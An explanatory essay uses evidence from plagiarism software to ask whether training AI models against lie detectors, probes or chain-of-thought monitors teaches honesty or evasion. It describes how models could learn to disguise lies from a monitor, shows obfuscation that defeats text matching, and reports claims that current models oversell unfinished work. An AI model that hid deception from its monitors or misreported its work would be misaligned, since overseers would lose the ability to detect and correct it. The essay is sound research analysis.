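# Does training against a detector teach honesty or evasion? The evidence from plagiarism detection

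## How plagiarism checkers work, and what it means to train against a detector

Plagiarism detection is the search for passages that an author took from another work without acknowledgement. Universities have used software for it since the 1990s, and many students now write knowing that a program will check their work before a teacher does. Such a program is one example of a detector, meaning any procedure that sorts work or statements into acceptable and suspect. A student can get past a detector through honesty or through evasion, which means staying dishonest while no longer being flagged. An AI language model could likewise learn either one when its developers reward it for answers that a lie detector does not flag. Experiments of that kind are recent, while the evidence on students and plagiarism software goes back more than twenty years. Training a student is very different from training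 a language model, so the older evidence can only suggest what to look for in the newer experiments.

### From runs of words to a score

Most plagiarism checkers for essays are text-matching software, which finds passages that a submission shares with stored documents. The software cuts the submission into short, overlapping runs of consecutive words. It looks up each run in an index, a prepared list of which documents contain which runs. When neighbouring runs appear in the same document, it joins them into one passage. Then it counts the words in all such passages.

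The minimum length of a matching run is a choice. *Rational Ignorance in Education* (Dee and Jacob, 2010) describes a study of Croatian medical students that used an early tool, WCopyfind, to flag text when six or more consecutive words matched a source. The following example uses two invented sentences, the first from a stored document and the second from a student's essay.

> The canal opened in 1827 and carried coal from the upper valley to the port for sixty years.
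>
> Built by local investors, the canal carried coal from the upper valley to the port until the railway came.

The student's sentence has 19 words and so contains 14 runs of six words. Four of those runs also occur in the stored sentence, the first being "carried coal from the upper valley". Together they form a nine-word passage, which is 47% of the student's sentence. Both sentences also contain "the canal", but a two-word match is too short to count.

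With a minimum of three words, a program would also flag phrases like "to the port", which honest writers share by accident. A longer minimum avoids this but misses more copying. Turnitin, now the best-known checker, originally required a longer match than WCopyfind. Its chief executive told Education Week (2000) that it flagged every match of eight or more consecutive words. The nine-word passage counts as a match under either rule, but changing the single word "upper" would leave two runs of four words, which neither rule would catch. Word-for-word matching cannot avoid this weakness, because the minimum that protects honest writers also lets shorter copied runs through.

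The result is a similarity score, the share of the submission that matches other documents:

similarity score = matched words ÷ total words

An essay of 2,000 words with 300 matched words scores 15%. According to Turnitin's guide for students, essays are compared with current and archived web content, thousands of periodicals and journals, and work that other students have submitted. In a footnote to *"Responsible" Use of AI in Education is a Range* (2026), Turnitin reported that 6.16% of submissions since April 2023 were more than 80% similar to stored text, and that 91% of those mainly matched other student papers. The 6.16% figure is not a rate of cheating, because a student who submits two drafts to the same repository can score 100% on the second.

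A person therefore has to interpret the score. Turnitin calls it "a Similarity score, not a plagiarism score" in its help pages and requires human review in every case, since the software also highlights properly cited quotations, bibliographies and common phrases. In an example from the company's guide for students, Eric gets hold of Jane's paper and hands it in first, scoring 25%. Jane hands in her paper a few days later and scores 100%, even though she wrote it. Low scores are no more reliable, because the software cannot match text to a source it has not stored.

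In a 2001 case at the University of Virginia, many more students were reported for matching papers than were found guilty. The physics professor Lou Bloomfield wrote a program that compared the term papers from his course with one another, and he eventually reported 158 students to the university's Honor Committee, according to *The Bloomfield Cases* (Batts and Barksdale, 2019). The committee formally accused 59 and found 20 guilty at a hearing, while others left the university without taking part in one. The number who had cheated could differ from both the number reported and the number found guilty.

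### The tools and their reach

Checkers for program code came first. MOSS, short for Measure Of Software Similarity, dates from 1994, according to Stanford's *A System for Detecting Software Similarity*, the page teachers still use to access the free service. JPlag followed in 1996 at Karlsruhe, where a team still develops it, according to Helmholtz's *JPlag* entry in a directory of research software. In *JPlag*, its designers Prechelt, Malpohl and Philippsen (2000) evaluated it on 12 sets of Java programs. Both tools compare the structure of programs and ignore details such as variable names. *Same Same But Different* (Maisch, Schmid and colleagues, 2025) describes them as the most widely used checkers of their type. User counts are hard to find, but demand for MOSS rose so sharply when teaching went online in 2020 that its operators moved it to a larger machine.

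Turnitin introduced its service in 1998 and opened its website to a wider public in early 2000. It now has over 16,000 institutions as customers and has served more than 71 million students, according to Turnitin's *Media kit*. Almost three-quarters of California's community colleges and nearly the whole state university system use it, according to PBS's *Why colleges pay millions every year for faulty plagiarism detection*.

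The British universities of Southampton, Newcastle and Westminster decided in 2026 not to renew their Turnitin contracts, as Luckhurst (2026) reported in *More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts as Concerns Mount*. In November University College London announced that it would phase out Turnitin's submission and marking tool during the academic year, according to Times Higher Education's *UCL rethinks Turnitin use amid AI training concerns* (2026). Most of the stated reasons concern new licence terms on the use of student work in AI tools. Turnitin denies training a generative model on student work, but says it does train a classifier to recognise AI-written text. Westminster gave a reason more relevant to evasion, calling the plagiarism checker "largely ineffective against the most significant current integrity risk", by which it meant students having AI produce their work. The software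 can't match new text to an original because there is none in its database.

### Two error rates and a class of 1,000

Two rates measure how well a detector separates dishonest cases from honest ones. The true positive rate is the share of dishonest cases it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of honest cases it flags.

Suppose a class hands in 1,000 papers, of which 33 contain plagiarism. Dee and Jacob found this 3.3% rate in ordinary courses at a selective American college; the other numbers here are invented. A detector flags 30 of the 33 plagiarised papers, a true positive rate of 91%, and 29 of the 967 honest ones, a false positive rate of 3%. Almost half of the 59 flagged papers are honest, because honest papers far outnumber plagiarised ones.

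Real scores behave in much the same way. Dee and Jacob ran more than 1,200 papers through Turnitin and had several reviewers read the reports behind the higher scores:

| Similarity score | Share of papers with plagiarised content |
|---|---|
| 15 or higher | about half |
| 11 to 15 | about a third |
| 8 to 10 | 16% |

Many of the false alarms came from oddly formatted bibliographies and from quotations that students had set off with margins instead of quotation marks. Lowering the threshold catches more plagiarism, but a larger proportion of the papers added at each step are honest. The table gives no true positive rate because the reviewers did not check the papers with low scores, so they could not know how much plagiarism those papers contained. Successfully disguised plagiarism would also be in that group. The 3.3% has the same limitation, because it counts plagiarism only in papers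 that scored 11 or more.

### Three options and the price of each

A student with an essay due can write it honestly, copy openly, or copy and disguise the copying. The usual disguise is obfuscation, which means altering copied material so that the detector no longer flags it. Some students instead switch to a form of cheating that the detector does not cover, which is called displacement. The standard example is contract cheating, in which someone else produces the work. An essay mill is a business that sells such work. The reasoning below also applies to students who buy essays, except that they spend money instead of the effort a disguise would take.

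Disguise pays when

effort of disguise + (chance of penalty × size of penalty) < effort of honest work

with everything in the same unit. Let that be hours. An honest essay takes 20, and the student dreads the penalty about as much as losing 100. Open copying takes one hour. With no software, a teacher might catch one copied essay in fifty, so copying costs 1 + 2 = 3 hours and beats honest work easily. Now the university buys a checker that raises the chance of a penalty to 60%. Open copying costs 61 hours, and nobody sensible does it. But if a disguise takes six hours and fails one time in twenty, it costs 6 + 5 = 11, still well below 20. The checker has ended open copying and put disguised copying in its place. Had the disguise taken 16 hours, it would have cost 21, and honest work would have been the cheapest option by an hour.

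On this account, a detector only needs to be tedious to fool, and programming teachers have relied on this. Maisch and colleagues write that code checkers remain adequate as long as defeating them takes more effort than the assignment itself. This was long true for beginners, because disguising a program by hand requires a good understanding of programming, and a student with that understanding could do the exercise. Automatic tools for disguising code removed that requirement, as *Detecting Automatic Software Plagiarism via Token Sequence Normalization* (Sağlam, Brödel and colleagues, 2024) also argues. The comparison of effort leaves out the penalty, so where a university punishes cheating severely, a checker can remain adequate even if defeating it takes a little less effort than the assignment.

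Dee and Jacob cite research showing that instructors tend to put little effort into detecting plagiarism and to handle the cases they find informally and lightly, which makes the expected penalty small whatever the software can do. Their own results fit a model in which students plagiarise partly because they think detection and severe punishment are unlikely, and partly because they have a poor grasp of what plagiarism is. Even that poor grasp can be a rational choice, since weak enforcement gives students little reason to learn the rules; this is the "rational ignorance" in the paper's title. Nearly all the plagiarism in their sample consisted of sentences or parts of sentences without attribution, some of which could have come from careless note-taking. The inequality leaves out accidental plagiarism, conscience, and whatever the student would have learned by doing the work, so it shows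 when disguise is tempting but is a poor guide to how many students will disguise copied text.

### Training a model against a detector

Unlike a student choosing among options, a language model has a policy, which is its learned probability of giving each possible response to each input. Training changes the policy using a reward, a number assigned to each response. Responses with a high reward become more likely, and those with a low reward less likely. Training against a detector means making its verdict part of the reward, for instance by subtracting points whenever the detector flags a response as a lie.

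The simplest detector to train against is a fixed classifier, one that does not change while the writers or models it is used on adapt to it. Turnitin is only roughly fixed, since the company keeps adding documents and revising the software, but it changes little within a student's term. If training finds a blind spot in a fixed classifier, the blind spot remains.

Whether training finds a detector's blind spot depends partly on where the examples come from. In on-policy training, the model learns from its own fresh attempts, like a student who gets a score on each new draft. If a draft contains a lie that the detector misses, the reward goes up and similar lies become more common in the next round. In off-policy training, the model learns from a fixed set of examples, like a student given a folder of other people's marked essays. It has less opportunity to discover a new trick this way,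 but it can still learn any trick in the folder that got a good mark.

The remaining term is the KL penalty (after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler), a cost for drifting away from the behaviour of a reference model, usually the model as it was before this round of training. To compute the drift, take the responses that the trained model gives, work out how many times likelier each has become than it was in the reference model, and average the logarithms of those ratios. Training then aims for the highest value of

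average reward − β × drift

where β (beta) sets how heavily drift counts. The mathematics has an exact solution: the best policy gives each response in proportion to its share in the reference model multiplied by e^(reward/β).

Suppose raters, who cannot recognize lies, give an honest answer 1 point and a pleasing lie 2. Each lie the detector flags loses 2 points. If the detector flags plain lies but misses disguised ones, a plain lie scores 0, an honest answer 1 and a disguised lie 2.

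| Response | Share in reference model | Reward | Best policy, β = 0.1 | Best policy, β = 0.5 | Best policy, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 60% | 1 | under 1% | 83% | 64% |
| Plain lie | 39% | 0 | almost none | 7% | 34% |
| Disguised lie | 1% | 2 | over 99% | 10% | 1% |

With a light penalty, training turns a model that almost never disguised its lies into one that almost always does. A moderate penalty discourages disguise because it was rare in the reference model, and honest answers replace most of the plain lies. A very heavy penalty leaves the model close to where it started, with most of its plain lies intact. The penalty works rather like effort in the student's calculation, but it favours whatever behaviour was already common, so it would have worked against honesty if the reference model had rarely been honest.

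### Passing and being honest

A fixed detector gives an honest response and a well-disguised lie the same verdict, so we cannot tell from its verdicts alone which of the two training has produced. In the class of 1,000, the detector flagged 59 papers in the first year, 30 of them plagiarised. If 20 of those 30 students write their own papers the next year, the detector flags the other 10 students' papers and about 30 honest ones, roughly 40 in all. If the same 20 students instead learn to disguise their copying, it flags the other 10 students' papers and the usual 29 honest ones, 39 in all.

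The teacher sees a drop of about a third either way. In the first case 13 plagiarised papers remain in the class, and in the second 33 still do, but the true positive rate has fallen from 91% to 30%. Telling the two cases apart requires evidence from outside the detector. A teacher can read a random sample of the papers that passed, or question students about what they wrote. For a language model, researchers can compare its answers with facts they already know, or use a held-out detector, which they keep out of training and use only to check the result.

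## Three views: detectors teach evasion, detectors can teach honesty, detectors should only check

Everyone in this dispute accepts that a detector can give a well-disguised lie the same result as an honest answer. They disagree about what a teacher or an AI developer should do with the detector. Some expect that rewarding students or models for passing will teach them to disguise dishonesty. Others think that detectors can make honesty easier to learn than evasion if they are good and varied enough. A third group would train on something else and use the detector only to check the result. The debate about AI has taken place mostly in blog posts and their comment threads since 2022, and some participants hold parts of two views. Teachers and software companies have made similar arguments, though seldom in such general terms.

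Much of the AI argument depends on what the detector reads. It can read a model's final answer, its chain of thought (the reasoning the model writes before answering), or its internals (the numbers the network computes to produce each word). Researchers call a small classifier that reads those numbers a probe, and they usually call a detector that reads text a monitor.

### Selecting for what the detector misses

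Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), stated the first view in a 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be fatal. It is point 27 in MIRI's edited version, *AGI Ruin*. Yudkowsky argues that training against a detector of "unaligned" thoughts, meaning thoughts directed at something other than what the developers want, encourages both better thoughts and "unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect". He does not estimate the relative strength of the two effects. His pessimism depends on neighbouring points, which say that a very capable AI considers options its overseers never think of and can deceive them by choosing what to show them. If that is right, even a small push towards hiding becomes dangerous as models improve.

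Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, turned this into a prohibition in 2025 and called the prohibited practice "the most forbidden technique". *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), a post that reaches the opposite conclusion, quotes his rule at length ("CoT" stands for chain of thought). The rule allows developers to train a model on its final output, but never on the method that led to the output or on the tool they use to inspect that method. Mowshowitz argues that developers need the tool to find out when the model is misbehaving. Training on it would teach the model to defeat it, and developers would then miss misbehavior when they most need to see it.

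John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objects even to training on outputs. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), he imagines a software executive who pays developers for every change that reduces the error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop reporting errors, the programs fail silently, and the customers are no better off. Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's behaviour and training raises the ratings, similarly fixes some problems and makes the remaining ones harder to see. In one real case, a system trained to grasp a ball learned to hold its hand in front of the ball, which looked like a grasp to the person watching.

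Training against a detector can produce evasion without anyone intending it, because selection keeps whatever scores well. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* compares repeated rounds of this training to natural selection. Training for ability keeps producing new bad behaviours and the detector eliminates the ones it catches, so over many generations the survivors are increasingly the ones it misses. The post still favours conditions over a ban. A company that trains this way would also have to publish the earlier version of the model and run its safety evaluations on that version.

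The general principle is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to collapse once policymakers use them for control. MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, explains it in terms of probability. Suppose you want A, notice that A is likely whenever B is true, and therefore push for B. You will often get B with no more A than before. You hoped the chance of A would rise to P(A | B), its probability given B, but it stayed at P(A).

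The invented class of 1,000 papers fits this closely. The detector passed 941 papers, of which three contained plagiarism, so 99.7% of the papers that passed were honest. If all 33 plagiarists successfully disguise their copying, the detector passes 971 papers, of which 938, or 96.6%, are honest. The honest share of the whole class is 96.7%, so a pass is no longer evidence that a paper is honest.

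Susan Schorn, a writing coordinator at the University of Texas at Austin, has made a related case against Turnitin. *Is Plagiarism Down?* (Montgomery, 2015) quotes her calling it a "policing tool that doesn't actually work" and comparing it to making people take off their shoes at the airport. In her 2015 test, it missed 39% of the plagiarism. According to Higher Ed Dive, Schorn thinks universities that keep using the software despite its known failures are in effect lying to students to teach them about dishonesty. The Council of Writing Program Administrators, an American association, has objected that such software turns writing teachers from coaches into enforcers.

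Schorn measured what the software missed in test essays, so her figures show how much room there is for evasion but not how many students use it. Still, gaps that large give students plenty to find, and a university that takes a pass as proof of honesty has little reason to look further. The Council objects instead that policing takes up time teachers could spend showing students how to use a source.

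Enforcement by software might also teach students too narrow a rule. Montgomery cites a 2013 European project which found that 40% of students were unsure what counts as plagiarism. They recognised direct copying as plagiarism, but not rewording ideas without credit. Text-matching software makes roughly the same distinction, but this is weak evidence that it caused the confusion, because direct copying is also the easiest part of the rule to understand.

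One commenter accused Wentworth of treating a matter of degree as all or nothing. If human feedback fixes some problems and hides others, it could still be enough to make AI systems safe, provided developers don't overuse it. Wentworth replied that companies will train away visible problems anyway, because customers complain about them, so safety researchers add nothing by working on the method. This may be a good reason for researchers to work on something else, but it doesn't settle how much of the improvement is real.

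### Better and more varied proxies

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, thinks developers have no choice but to train on proxies, measurable stand-ins for the behaviour they want. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, he describes the current convention that training on a model's behaviour is fine and training on its chain of thought is bad, while hardly anyone trains on its internals. He sees no fundamental reason for this boundary and calls the objection to training on internals an "isolated demand for rigor". Internals may even be the best place to look for some things, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew someone was watching.

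Nanda also argues that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network during training, generally finds the easiest way to do well. If a model can do well at a task only by beating the detector, the detector has to withstand every method that training finds. If the model could also do well honestly, beating the detector only has to be harder to learn than honesty, which Nanda considers a much easier requirement to meet. Programming teachers make the same comparison when they ask whether disguising a copied program takes longer than writing one.

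*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* develops this into a fuller proposal. Its author thinks that current models are mostly helpful and honest, and that training on proxies helped to make them so. These proxies include human ratings and, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a second model's judgements based on written principles. The author would now train against several detectors that look at different things, so that one catches the easiest way of evading another. For example, a model might keep its intentions out of its chain of thought and still cheat in the code it writes. If a monitor reads both, doing the task properly may be easier than hiding the cheating in two places.

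The same post also recommends a better response to misbehaviour than penalising it. A judge that catches misbehaviour can describe it in general terms, and developers can then train the model to reason from the principle involved. The model may then also stop committing versions of the offence that the judge would have missed. Similarly, a writing teacher who finds a copied paragraph might devote the next lesson to paraphrase and citation. The Council of Writing Program Administrators might object less to a detector used this way.

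The claim that proxies have worked so far is the weakest part of the argument. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, says current models oversell unfinished work, play down problems in it and fail to point out obvious flaws unless asked. The post's author takes these criticisms seriously. Wentworth could fairly reply that training on how good an answer looks should produce exactly these faults. The author expects the leftover problems to be mostly small and visible, so that other proxies can still catch them. That prediction is hard to test because it concerns faults nobody has found yet.

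In education, the matching case combines deterrence with habit. A checker makes copying riskier, which should discourage students who copy partly because they expect to get away with it, as in the model that Dee and Jacob's results fit. Those students then write their own essays and get better at it. In the earlier calculation, an honest essay took 20 hours, while copying and disguising one took the equivalent of 11. If practice cut the honest essay to ten hours, it would become the faster option even if the checker didn't improve, unless students also got faster at disguising copied work, as they probably would. But if the university then dropped the checker, open copying would again take three hours, less than either alternative. For honesty to outlast the checker, students would also have to start caring about doing the work themselves.

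According to Montgomery, Turnitin says that plagiarism fell by 39% in universities and 33% in high schools that used its service. Montgomery adds that the tool has made students and teachers more aware of what plagiarism is. The reported figures would fall if students were deterred from plagiarizing, but also if they disguised their copying successfully, as in the class of 1,000.

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* applies a version of the habit argument to AI models. It suggests that values may be "sticky", so a model trained towards honesty while it is too weak to fool the test might stay honest once it is able to. The same training later, after the model has settled on other values, would only teach it to fake honesty. The comparison is with tests of cultural values that work well on children but often fail with adults. By that reasoning, a university should concentrate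 its checking on first-year students, before they have learned to evade detection.

### Keeping the detector out of training

Bronson Schoen, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments on Nanda's post that the objection to training on internals doesn't hold them to a special standard. Schoen thinks the priority is to have a held-out detector left at the end. A model's internal computation produces its chain of thought, which in turn shapes its answer. Developers who train only on answers can still check the reasoning and then the internals, but those who train on the internals have no earlier step to check. If the bad behaviour then disappears from view, they would naturally suspect that the model has learned to hide it in its internals.

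Nanda answered that "internals" covers many tools and that one type of probe may survive when another breaks. He also questions how much there is to protect, since he knows of no lie detector that he trusts. He worries more about retraining the probe every hundred steps or so to keep up with the model. He expects this to make the training more effective and eventually to produce a model that no probe can read. After training against a frozen probe, by contrast, researchers can probably fit a new one to the finished model. Updating the detector during training may therefore close the blind spots of a fixed classifier but undermine the final check.

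Part of Schoen's argument is that AI companies assume a useful training method does not cause hiding until someone proves that it does, when the companies should have to prove that it doesn't. Companies can also train against a detector by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic did this with the chain of thought of its model Claude Mythos Preview in around 8% of training episodes. It was at least the second such incident at the company. Even a developer who believes detectors should only check therefore needs good procedures to avoid training against them.

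MacDermott calls training on a misalignment detector "doomed" and recommends using it only for validation, which means testing the finished model and discarding it if it fails. In his illustration, Alice and Bob each want to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French, and they test people by asking them to translate one sentence. Alice stops people in the street until she finds someone who can translate it, and that person really does speak French. Bob puts the offer and the sentence on a poster, and the first passer-by gets a translation from ChatGPT and collects the money. In MacDermott's worked example for AI, developers with a test that is easy to get round have a 10% chance of an aligned model if they train on it and a 50% chance if they only validate with it.

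Several people found this too simple. One commenter noted that the example gives each training idea an independent chance of success, whereas in reality most may work or nearly all may fail together. MacDermott agreed that validation matters most when some ideas work and others don't. He also accepted that it achieves little if aligned models are very rare or the detectors are poor.

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* is a direct reply to him. Its main point follows from Bayes' rule, which gives the odds that a model is honest once it has passed:

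odds after passing = (chance that an honest model passes ÷ chance that a dishonest one passes) × odds before the test

Training on the detector usually shrinks the fraction in brackets, but it may also raise the odds before the test. Suppose that without such training one model in five is honest, which is odds of 1 to 4, and that honest models are eight times as likely to pass. The odds after passing are then 2 to 1. If training on the detector makes it useless, the fraction falls to 1. The developers still do better if the training produces more than two honest models for each dishonest one, but they would have trouble finding out whether it had, since their test no longer works.

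The same author also doubts that a company would throw away more than a few training runs if each cost $10 billion. A university is in a harder position because it cannot replace a cohort of students. It can only penalise the ones it catches, and once students know about the penalty, they respond to the detector as well. A check on students is therefore strictly held out only if the result has no consequences for them or they don't expect the check.

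Some of the disagreement has narrowed to which tests to keep out of training. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, sees no strong reason in principle to rule out training on the chain of thought, as long as there is some test that nobody trains on, or on anything remotely similar to it. He thinks the chain of thought is the best candidate for that test. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026) credits Kokotajlo with the best statement of the real red line, and its author would not rule out any proxy in advance if uncorrelated measures remain for validation. But correlation is hard to judge, because two detectors can share a blind spot, or training against one can degrade the other without anyone noticing.

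*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* also supports keeping some detectors out of training, but with less certainty that this is essential. A commenter objected that held-out tests are standard throughout machine learning and that going without one would be a desperate measure for an emergency. The author replied that parents rarely avoid teaching a child how to behave in a situation just to keep it as a fair test of the child's upbringing, but admitted that the analogy is imperfect.

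### Where the views part

Some of this is a quarrel about caution and the burden of proof, which no experiment will settle. The rest depends on questions of fact:

- Did dishonesty fall, or did it move? If detectors mostly teach evasion, flagged copying should fall while disguised copying and bought essays increase. If they deter, the total should fall.
- Is disguise cheaper than honesty? Nanda's path of least resistance depends on this as much as the programming teachers' rule of thumb does. The answer can differ between an essay and a beginner's coding exercise, and a new tool that automates the disguise can reverse it.
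- Can any design remove the gain from disguise? Combining varied detectors is one attempt. Another is normalisation, which converts different versions of the same content to one standard form before comparing them, so that some disguises simply vanish. Yudkowsky would expect a capable enough opponent to find whatever is left.
- Can the judged party learn from the verdict? A student who sees the highlighted passages knows what to change, while one who sees only a mark has to guess. Developers have a similar choice with a probe. They can let training trace the probe's calculation backwards, which gives strong signals on how to break it, or they can merely add its score to the reward. Nanda finds the second less worrying. One commenter guessed that it would be worse, because what a model learns that way may fool other probes as well.
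- Do students resemble trained models? A student can feel ashamed of cheating, and writes perhaps a few dozen essays in a degree. A model makes a vast number of attempts, and training reinforces whatever scored well. Essay mills may be the closer parallel, since they produce work for many customers and have a commercial reason to repeat whatever gets through.

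## Did plagiarism fall when the software arrived?

The amount of matched text fell in most places where somebody measured it before and after the software arrived. It is harder to tell whether students became more honest. The software spread so fast that researchers had few universities without it to compare against. Britain had a national licence for Turnitin from 2002/3, and over 95% of its higher education institutions came to use it, according to EvidenceNet's *Dealing with plagiarism in the digital age*. Some universities also introduced citation lessons, clearer marking criteria or penalties in the same years. Students who copied less might have learned the rules or feared getting caught, and some who appeared to copy less might only have disguised it better.

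### Warning students about the software

The direct way to test whether fear of detection reduces plagiarism is to warn some students and not others. Youmans (2011), in *Does the adoption of plagiarism-detection software in higher education reduce plagiarism?*, did this with 90 final-year psychology students in two classes at California State University, Northridge. A randomly chosen half heard that Turnitin would scan their term papers, and the rest heard that a tutor would check them. Everyone had already learned how Turnitin worked and signed a contract promising not to cheat, so the groups differed mainly in the warning. The warned students plagiarised about as much as the others, though Youmans had expected them to plagiarise less.

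In 31% of the papers, at least a tenth of the writing was unoriginal, according to Times Higher Education's *Use of Turnitin software does not deter cheating, study finds* (2012). At that rate, with about 45 students in each group, chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to 19 percentage points, so a warning that cut the rate from 31% to 20% would probably have appeared to have no effect. The unwarned students also sat in the same classrooms as the warned ones and knew what Turnitin was, so some may have expected a scan anyway.

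In a second study, Youmans warned all 37 participants and had them write two papers. This time, at least a tenth of the text was unoriginal in 46% of papers. Students who knew more about the software plagiarised less on the first paper, but their knowledge made no difference on the second. They also reused the sources they had copied from before, which would be strange if they were learning to evade the software, because reusing a source gives the software another chance to find it.

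Four students across the two studies clearly broke the rules, and all four had received the warning. According to Times Higher Education, one admitted to copying on purpose for lack of time, and the other three said they did not know how to use sources properly. Youmans suggests that the students who plagiarised either doubted that the software would catch them or were "desperate". Both explanations fit the earlier comparison between the effort of honest work and the risk of a penalty. A student who doubts the software thinks a penalty is unlikely, and a student with an essay due in the morning may not have enough time left to do the work honestly.

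A threat seems to have worked much better in Croatia. Dee and Jacob summarise the results from the medical students whose essays went through WCopyfind. Three cohorts wrote an essay based on one of four scientific articles. The first cohort, 111 students in 2001/2, heard only that the essay had to be original. The next 87 also got a warning against plagiarism and an explanation of how to avoid it. The last 92, in 2004/5, heard that software would examine their essays and that plagiarists would face a penalty. The share of students with more than 10% matched text fell from 66% in the first cohort to 11% in the last. The first two cohorts copied 17% and 21% of their text, and the last copied 2%.

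The explanation alone had little or no effect, while announcing the software and penalties apparently had a large one. The explicit penalty may help explain the contrast with Youmans. The assignment may too, because these students knew that the instructor had all four articles and so could not hope that the checker lacked their source. But the students were not randomly assigned to cohorts, and other things could have changed at the medical school over three years. An essay that closely paraphrased its article would also have scored low.

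*Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026) reports that plagiarism at the University of Botswana fell from 20.5% to 16.2% after a warning about Turnitin, most sharply among the worst cases. Youmans could not have detected an effect that small. The effect may also be temporary. *Originality Detection Software In A Graduate Policy Course* (2011) describes a social work class in which similarity scores fell after the class started using Turnitin, then rose partway back.

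In Tabach's own experiment, 21 people wrote short opinion pieces on remote work with access to a chatbot. Twelve saw a notice that an AI detection tool would analyse their submission, but the notice did not mention any penalty or explain what such a tool looks for. Tabach measured how much of each piece matched a chatbot reply word for word, on a scale from 0 to 1. The warned writers scored 0.953 and the others 0.978, so both groups pasted most of their text from the chatbot and the warning made no measurable difference.

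Yet when 251 judges were asked to pick the human-written piece from each pair, they chose the warned writer's 54% of the time. If that result is real, it is a small case of evasion, since the warned writers relied on AI as much as the others but their work passed as human slightly more often. The evidence is thin, though. The 1,999 judgements all concern the same 41 texts, so a few writers with a natural style could account for the gap, and Tabach's significance test treats every judgement as independent. Tabach also alternated the notice between participants instead of assigning it at random.

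### Teaching without a threat

Dee and Jacob kept the threat roughly constant and changed what students knew. In autumn 2007 they recruited 28 social-science and humanities courses, in which 573 students wrote 1,256 papers. They paired the courses, with the same professor where possible, and randomly chose one in each pair for a tutorial that students had to take before they could upload a paper. The tutorial had 18 screens of definitions, side-by-side examples of correct and incorrect uses of a source, and advice such as taking careful notes. A nine-question quiz followed, with feedback on each answer. Over 97% of the students finished it, and none knew they were part of a study.

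J-PAL's *Student Plagiarism and Rational Ignorance in the United States* reports plagiarism in 3.3% of papers from the ordinary courses and about 1.3% of papers from the courses with the tutorial, a reduction of roughly two thirds. The ordinary course had the higher rate in 11 of the 14 pairs of courses and the lower rate in only one.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Dee and Jacob's preferred estimate, which compares class averages and adjusts for differences between students, is a reduction of 2.3 percentage points from a base of 5.6%, or 41%. (The base is higher than the rate across all papers because a small class counts as much as a large one.) The pairs of classes taught by the same professor should be the best matched, but they included just 438 papers, and their reduction of 1.1 points could easily have been due to chance.

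An experiment like this can help separate ignorance from intent. People who copy by mistake will stop, or at least copy less, once they learn the rule, but a lesson in citation gives no new reason to be honest to those who already know the rule and copy on purpose. However, a compulsory tutorial might also frighten people by showing that the university cares about plagiarism.

To check for this, Dee and Jacob surveyed the students about a month after the semester ended. Almost everyone who had taken the tutorial answered three questions about plagiarism correctly, compared with 87% of the others. The two groups did not clearly differ in how likely they thought a professor was to notice or report plagiarism. Even students who hadn't taken the tutorial mostly agreed that their instructor would detect it, averaging 4.0 on a five-point scale. This is some evidence against the idea that students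 plagiarise because they think detection is unlikely, although only 51% of students responded and the worst offenders may not have been among them. Dee and Jacob did find a rise in the perceived risk of detection and punishment when they used different statistical controls, and they leave open whether deterrence played a part.

The tutorial helped weaker students most. It cut plagiarism by roughly 10 percentage points among those with SAT scores below 1,200, who made up slightly less than a tenth of the sample. Dee and Jacob extrapolate that a student with the average national score of 1,017 would plagiarise in 17.7% of papers, though almost no one in their sample scored that low. If they are right, a tutorial might achieve more at an ordinary college than at this selective one.

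If much of the plagiarism a detector flags comes from ignorance, the argument that detectors teach evasion applies to fewer students than the number of flagged papers suggests. A student who didn't know a citation was needed has nothing to hide and only needs to learn the rule. The Croatian students did not respond to an explanation, but about a fifth of their text was copied, which is hard to do by mistake. Dee and Jacob, by contrast, found mostly stray sentences and phrases.

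A medical college in Qatar also reported improvement after it taught students about plagiarism and the college's policy on it. The share of teachers who had seen no plagiarism rose from 12% in 2013 to 37% in 2017, according to *Faculty perceptions of student plagiarism and interventions to tackle it*. The study had no comparison group.

### Turnitin's five-year figures

Turnitin has far more data than any of these researchers. The 39% fall that Montgomery quotes comes from 1,003 American colleges and universities that had used the service for five years. The company tracked the share of submitted papers in which at least half the text matched other documents. That share rose slightly in the second year and ended 39.1% below where it started, according to Inside Higher Ed. It fell in every category of institution, by between 19.1% and 77.9%. The average fall was 59.3% at two-year colleges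 and 31.8% at four-year institutions, according to Plagiarism Today's *New Turnitin Study on the Impact of Plagiarism Detection in Higher Education*.

Thomas Dee, who co-wrote the paper on the tutorial experiment, told Inside Higher Ed that he did not find the study convincing. Professors whose students plagiarize most may adopt the software first, and those with less of a problem may join later. The average would then fall even if no student changed. Suppose early adopters receive 1,000 papers a year, 10% of which are mostly matched text, and later adopters add 2,000 papers a year, with a rate of 4%. The university's overall rate would fall from 10% to 6% (180 of 3,000 papers), a 40% drop. Dee also pointed out that universities may have introduced Turnitin together with other measures against plagiarism.

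Chris Harrick, Turnitin's vice president of marketing, replied that the baseline year had to contain at least 10% as many submissions as the most recent one. This excludes universities that were barely using the service at first, but submissions could still grow tenfold, so many of the later ones could come from late adopters.

Resubmitted drafts could also distort the figures, since a second draft can match the first. If a university stopped storing drafts, its scores would fall even if students copied as much as before. But the database kept growing, which should have raised scores, so copying might have fallen by more than the figures show.

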